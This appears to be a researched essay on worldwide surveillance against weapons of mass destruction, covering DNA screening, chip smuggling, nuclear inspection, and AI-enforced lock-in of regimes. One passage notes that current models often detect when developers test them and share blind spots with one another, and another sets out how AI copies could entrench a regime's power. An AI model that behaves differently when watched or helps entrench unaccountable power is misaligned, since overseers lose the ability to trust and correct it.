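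The companies may be a bigger weakness. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise the American screening rules within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Laboratories that own DNA-making machines can also avoid screening altogether unless the machines do it.

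Structured transparency is easier to apply to DNA synthesis screening than to video. A free service called SecureDNA compares encrypted DNA orders with an encrypted list of dangerous sequences. Customers keep their research private, and nobody learns from the service which sequences are on the list.

Monitoring laboratories helps less against insiders and people who never register. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though a later review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it. In 2022 a city inspector in Reedley, California, found an unlicensed laboratory after noticing a garden hose sticking out of a supposedly empty building.

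Large computing clusters are easier to find because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, but chips can still go missing. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of advanced chips, many of them to China. Better methods also make small clusters more capable. If a dangerous AI model needs 100,000 chips today and the number falls by two-thirds each year, about 1,200 will be enough in four years. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, eventually including those at universities and ordinary businesses.

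Like restrictions on materials, narrow monitoring works only while a weapon depends on something scarce.

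## What changes at world scale

Bostrom wants the system in every country, since a pathogen released in an unmonitored country could kill people everywhere. Independent governments could run it together, one powerful state could impose it on the others, or a world government could replace them all. Each step towards central control makes gaps in monitoring easier to close but leaves people with fewer places to go if the system is used against them.

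### Exemptions and spying

Suppose 50 countries of equal size agree to monitor everyone and share their alarms. Each government will want to exempt its spies, ministers and weapons scientists. Suppose this secrecy is worth $1 billion a year to a government, and each country's exemptions add 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $100 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the country responsible bears only a fiftieth of it, or $200 million, so it gains $800 million overall. If all 50 countries make these exemptions, each gets $1 billion a year in benefits but bears $10 billion a year in expected harm.

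The Soviet Union made a secret exemption of this kind for biological weapons. It signed the 1972 treaty banning them, which did not provide for inspections, and then expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. A state laboratory has far more money and expertise than a lone plotter, so these exemptions could leave some of the most dangerous people unwatched.

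Governments would also be tempted to spy on one another through the system. In the 1990s UN inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons, and in January 1999 American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. Iraq had long complained of this and kept inspectors out until late 2002.

A network with recordings of every foreign minister and general would be a much more valuable target than a national one. Countries could keep the recordings at home and share only encrypted matches. But each country would still control its own cameras, so a government that wanted to hide a laboratory could supply false footage.

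### A single hold-out

If one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction, the world has about 8,000 potential attackers, and a country of eight million that refuses to take part in the surveillance has eight of them. A system that catches 99% of the plotters elsewhere would miss about 80, so the extra eight would matter fairly little if everyone stayed at home. But plotters would have good reason to move to that country, and if 5% of the world's total did, it would shelter 400. Other countries could close their borders to people coming from there, but a contagious disease might still get through.

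Persuading every country to take part, and keep taking part, would be very hard. The UN has 193 members. If each has a 99% chance of complying in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them comply is only 14%. To raise that to 90%, each country would need about a 99.95% chance of complying.

### What nuclear inspection has achieved

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the closest thing to a worldwide monitoring system for weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must declare their nuclear material. IAEA inspectors check the accounts, seal and film the stores, and test samples. They aim to notice if roughly enough material for one bomb goes missing, which they define as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The treaty does not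 require these inspections in the five countries that had tested a bomb by 1967.

The inspectors have a good record with material that countries declare. Most secret programmes, however, came to light in other ways.

| Country | What it hid | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Several methods of enriching uranium | Inspections after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War |
| North Korea | How much plutonium it had made | IAEA samples in 1992 |
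| Iran | An enrichment plant at Natanz | An exiled opposition group in 2002 |
| Libya | Enrichment equipment and a bomb design | Western intelligence and Libya's own admission in 2003 |
| Syria | A reactor | Israeli intelligence, before an air strike in 2007 |

Routine inspection exposed only the North Korean case. In Iraq, inspectors had regularly visited declared buildings at a site where some of the secret work was done. The IAEA then sought the right to visit undeclared places at short notice. Countries have been able to grant it this right since 1997, but they can decline.

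North Korea had declared that it separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion. Chemical tests showed that it had separated plutonium several times, so it might have had a larger hidden stock. When the IAEA asked to inspect two waste sites in 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, which requires only three months' notice. It suspended that decision and, in 1994, agreed to freeze its programme. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal again a few weeks later, and tested a bomb in October 2006. The inspectors had caught North Korea cheating but could not make it stop. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that international bodies generally cannot use force and rely on weaker incentives such as aid and access to markets.

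Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme and close inspection in 2015. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The attacks damaged Iran's programme, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, and the world was left knowing less about the programme than before. The IAEA estimated that before the attacks Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but at the start of 2026 they still could not verify what had happened to that uranium.

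Inspection has probably still helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and only nine have them today, though alliances and sanctions also helped. But nuclear weapons are fairly easy to monitor, since making the material for them takes large plants and a long time. North Korea took almost four years to test a bomb after expelling the inspectors, while a government that left a biological monitoring system might become dangerous within weeks.

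### Enforcement by one dominant power

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. No country could veto its punishments, and the United States would give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused to accept the controls before the United States disarmed. It tested its own bomb in 1949, ending the American monopoly after four years.

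A future lead could be much larger. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to 95%. 80,000 Hours suggests that a country with advanced AI could become more powerful than all others combined, and might then get its way by threats alone. But Assadi also notes that a group of countries with only 5% of world output might still be able to resist if it had nuclear weapons.

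Enforcement can also encourage weaker states to arm. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea has cited Libya as proof that disarming was a mistake.

A dominant power would answer mainly to its own citizens. The American disputes over Section 702 were mostly about searches for Americans, while the number of foreign targets nearly quadrupled. If the United States monitored the world, about 96% of the people under surveillance would have no vote in American elections. The system could look entrenched to them even if it were accountable to Americans.

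### Caplan's warning about world government

The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known argument against unifying the world for safety in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. Totalitarian states try to control nearly every part of their citizens' lives. In extracts on Econlib (2005), Caplan writes that the best thing about them is that the main ones did not last very long. Nazi Germany lasted 12 years before losing a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China allowed more normal lives after Mao. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

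Caplan thinks luck played a large part. The founders were ruthless, but many of their successors lost faith in the system because they saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could hide the outside world from its future leaders, but it would then risk falling behind its rivals. He calls this the totalitarian dilemma. A world government would escape it, since it would have no rivals to fall behind and no freer country for its officials to envy. He therefore most fears movement towards world government and any technology that helps solve the problem of succession.

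Caplan, quoted on Econlib, gives a 5% probability that a "world totalitarian government" will appear within the next thousand years and then "last for a thousand years or more". He admits that this involves guesswork, and he shows no calculation. In the chapter, he adds that his estimate would fall to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and rise to 25% if it fell to one. These are also personal judgments, but they show that nearly all of his worry depends on political unification.

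In an older profile, 80,000 Hours restated Caplan's 5% as the risk of "perpetual" totalitarianism, which is a stronger claim than he made. Its newer profile quotes him correctly, and its own estimate of under 1% covers roughly the next century. The two estimates are closer than they look, because Caplan's 5% spread evenly over ten centuries is about 0.5% per century. However, he counts regimes that end after a thousand years, while 80,000 Hours is mainly concerned with ones that might never end.

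The evidence on succession is mixed. Mikhail Gorbachev fits Caplan's account well, but Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland and has kept North Korea's system in place. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites unpublished work by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

That small effect could become a large one in a surveillance state. Suppose a ruler has a 6% chance of being overthrown each year and a 2% chance of dying. The ruler then lasts 12.5 years on average, and removing the risk of death adds about four. If surveillance cuts the risk of overthrow to 0.5%, the average rises to 40 years, and removing the risk of death raises it to 200. Most dictators have lost power before age mattered much, so the historical average probably understates how much succession would matter to a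 ruler whom nobody could overthrow.

### How AI could keep a regime's goals fixed

Finnveden and colleagues examine a more extreme way to solve succession, in which AI takes over the work of governing. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. With such AI, they argue, an institution could pursue almost any goal for millions of years. They claim only that this would be feasible, and say little about how likely it is. Their argument has four steps:

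1. **Record the goal.** Laws leave room for dispute, so the institution stores AI systems, or perhaps digital copies of human minds, that can judge new cases as the founders would have. It keeps many copies in different places.
2. **Build AI that shares the goal.** This is easier than the usual problem of making AI safe, because human-level AI would be enough. An institution without competitors could also use slow and expensive methods.
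3. **Stop the goal from drifting.** AI that learns may change what it values. The institution therefore resets its systems often, has less-exposed copies supervise the others, and restarts the original version for important decisions. It can show several copies the evidence in different orders and compare their answers.
4. **Stay dominant.** The institution watches anyone who might build weapons of mass destruction, form a rival power or escape into space.

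The first step rests on well-understood mathematics. Suppose each copy of a record has a 1% chance of corruption each year, and the institution repairs all copies every year by majority vote. With seven copies, the annual chance of losing the record is about one in three million. With 21, it is about one in 30 quadrillion. These figures hold only if the copies fail independently. If a software flaw has a one in 10,000 chance each year of corrupting every copy at once, there is a 50% chance that it will destroy the record within about 7,000 years, however many copies there are.

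The cost of watching everyone may not be an obstacle either. In 2022, renting computing power roughly comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so one full-time AI guard per person would have cost about $87,600 a year. If the price fell tenfold each decade, which is within the range Finnveden and colleagues cite, the annual cost would drop below Bostrom's $140 after 28 years.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the first and last steps solid and are less sure of the middle two. Recent evidence supports that caution, since current models often detect signs that developers are testing them and can share blind spots. An institution that feared drift could forbid new philosophy or even halt technological progress. That option makes long survival on Earth more plausible, but also much bleaker. Finnveden and colleagues' main doubt about the last step is cybersecurity, because an attack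 could do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one.

The same methods could also protect good government. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists all change except the kinds it endorses, such as change by democratic vote. The philosopher William MacAskill describes a similar arrangement in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* (2025), where AI enforces a constitution and officials can ask an unchanged copy of the original AI what the constitution means. He compares this to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution in person. He also lists other ways for power to last, including immortal rulers and people who modify their minds so they can never change their beliefs. He thinks there is more than a one in three chance that AI will begin to improve explosively within ten years, which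 would bring these technologies much closer.

Rulers would not need all of this technology at the start. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which a short period of entrenchment gives rulers time to arrange a longer one. For example, a new world regime might have a 5% chance of falling in its first year, and its risk in later years would depend on how quickly it learned to protect itself.

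| Change in the yearly risk of falling | Chance of lasting indefinitely |
|---|---|
| Stays at 5% | 0% |
| Shrinks by 2% each year (to 4.9%, then 4.8%) | 8% |
| Shrinks by 10% each year (to 4.5%, then 4.05%) | 60% |

Nobody knows whether the risk would shrink this steadily, or at all. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could shape the very long-term future.

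### Why a world regime might decay

No government has ruled the whole world, but a few have ruled with almost no serious rivals. The Qin state conquered its last rival in 221 BC and united China. It divided households into small groups whose members had to report one another's crimes. When the First Emperor died in 210 BC, two officials hid the death and, by the traditional account, forged an order that made his eldest son kill himself. They put a younger son on the throne. Revolts broke out the next year, and the dynasty had fallen by 206 BC.

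The Tokugawa shoguns lasted much longer, ruling Japan from 1603 to 1868, mostly closed off from foreigners. They too made neighbours answer for one another, and they required regional lords to leave their families in the capital as hostages. Their rule ended 15 years after American warships arrived in 1853. These two cases fit Caplan's argument fairly well, since a failed succession ruined the Qin and contact with stronger outsiders helped bring down the Tokugawa. But the Qin also show that a regime can fall quickly without a foreign conqueror.

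Robin Hanson asks in *Will World Government Rot?* whether a world government would slowly lose its ability to function. He mainly compares it to a large software program, where each change tends to make the parts more dependent on one another. Later changes then take more work, and eventually the owners replace the whole program. Legal systems also grow more tangled. The number of possible conflicts rises much faster than the number of rules, since 100 rules form 4,950 pairs and 1,000 rules form almost 500,000. A world government also couldn't copy a neighbour's better system, as a badly run country can. Hanson also expects its politicians to spend more effort fighting over the spoils, because no outside threat would discipline them.

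Hanson points to a 2023 study of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. This is evidence against assuming that old regimes are secure. But most of those states had neighbours who could exploit their weakness, whereas a decaying world government might survive for a long time because nobody would be there to replace it. Hanson presents decay as a possibility to investigate and does not claim to have shown that it would happen. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he describes the opposite case, a world government that works well but has bad values, as the most worrisome.

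Changing values and unexpected events could also end a world regime. Assadi writes that someone wondering in the year 600 who might unite the Middle East and North Africa would have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam. AI that never aged could stop values from changing with each generation, but it would not necessarily help a regime foresee a movement like that. Assadi also notes that even a world government that lasted a million years would fill only a tiny part of the time that Earth can support life. That is a fair objection to calling lock-in permanent, but it would not help the people living under the regime.

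### Concentrated power as a cause of catastrophe

Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a world surveillance state could cause the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent. States caused the man-made disasters that have come closest to Bostrom's threshold of killing 15% of the world's people. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of humanity, and the Khmer Rouge killed at least a fifth of Cambodia's population in four years.

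In Tabarrok's account, even a regime that sincerely wanted to protect people would first have to stay in power, so it would crush dissent. It would also suppress more technology than safety required, because a stagnant society is easier to control, but it would want dangerous technology for itself. Bostrom suggests that a global institution could keep nuclear weapons in case a country tried to break away. If a small group captured such a regime, it could preside over billions of deaths and still be better off.

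A world government might prevent wars between states, which would be a large benefit. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's people. But civil wars can be just as destructive, and the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China killed at least 20 million.

Tabarrok prefers rapid technological progress, which he expects to produce antidotes such as vaccines and better protective equipment. This is the weaker half of his case, because antidotes might arrive too late. Even the first Covid vaccines, which were developed extraordinarily fast, took about 11 months to go from the virus's genetic sequence to approval, and a pathogen designed to kill could spread around the world much sooner. His objection to concentrated power doesn't depend on antidotes arriving in time. If a world regime cut the yearly risk of devastation by small groups from 0.5% to 0.1%, it would make people safer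 only if its own yearly risk of causing a comparable disaster was below 0.4%, or one in 250 years. Bostrom's paper gives no reason to be confident that the regime's risk would be that low.

### Capture, recovery and collapse without rivals

Control of the whole world would be a larger prize than control of one country, so more people would try to seize it. But no foreign power could install a puppet, and leaders could no longer use a foreign enemy as an excuse for emergency powers. The capture rate could therefore be higher or lower than in a single country.

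The recovery rate would very probably fall, because there would be no outside countries. East Germany's crisis grew when tens of thousands of people left through Hungary. A Cato Institute essay argues more generally that people under a world government could not "vote with their feet". Exiles would have nowhere to publish, leakers like Edward Snowden would have nowhere to hide, and no foreign state could refuse to sell the regime chips.

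Suppose a country's capture rate is 1% a year and its recovery rate is 2.5%, about the historical figure for autocracies. The table shows what happens if a world regime recovers only a tenth as often.

| Arrangement | Capture rate | Recovery rate | Share of time accountable | Average entrenched period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate countries | 1% | 2.5% | 71% | 40 years |
| World regime, same capture rate | 1% | 0.25% | 20% | 400 years |
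| World regime, capture twice as likely | 2% | 0.25% | 11% | 400 years |
| World regime, capture a tenth as likely | 0.1% | 0.25% | 71% | 400 years |

Safeguards would have to make capture ten times rarer just to restore the original share. Even then, a world regime would be less safe than separate countries, because everyone would be free or entrenched at the same time. With separate countries, some would nearly always be free and could help the others.

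The effect of world scale on collapse is harder to judge. Foreign powers removed only 16 of the 303 rulers in Svolik's data, so ending invasions would directly save few regimes. Rival states weaken regimes more by giving citizens another system to compare with their own, sheltering opponents and forcing governments to spend on defence. But foreign states also keep regimes in power, as the Soviet Union did in East Germany, and as Iran and Russia did in Syria. If a world regime's own forces stopped obeying it, it would have no ally to call for help.

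If a worldwide regime fell, every country would lose its protection at once. Rival factions might hold the weapons the regime had kept for itself, and would have the recordings of everyone who might oppose them.
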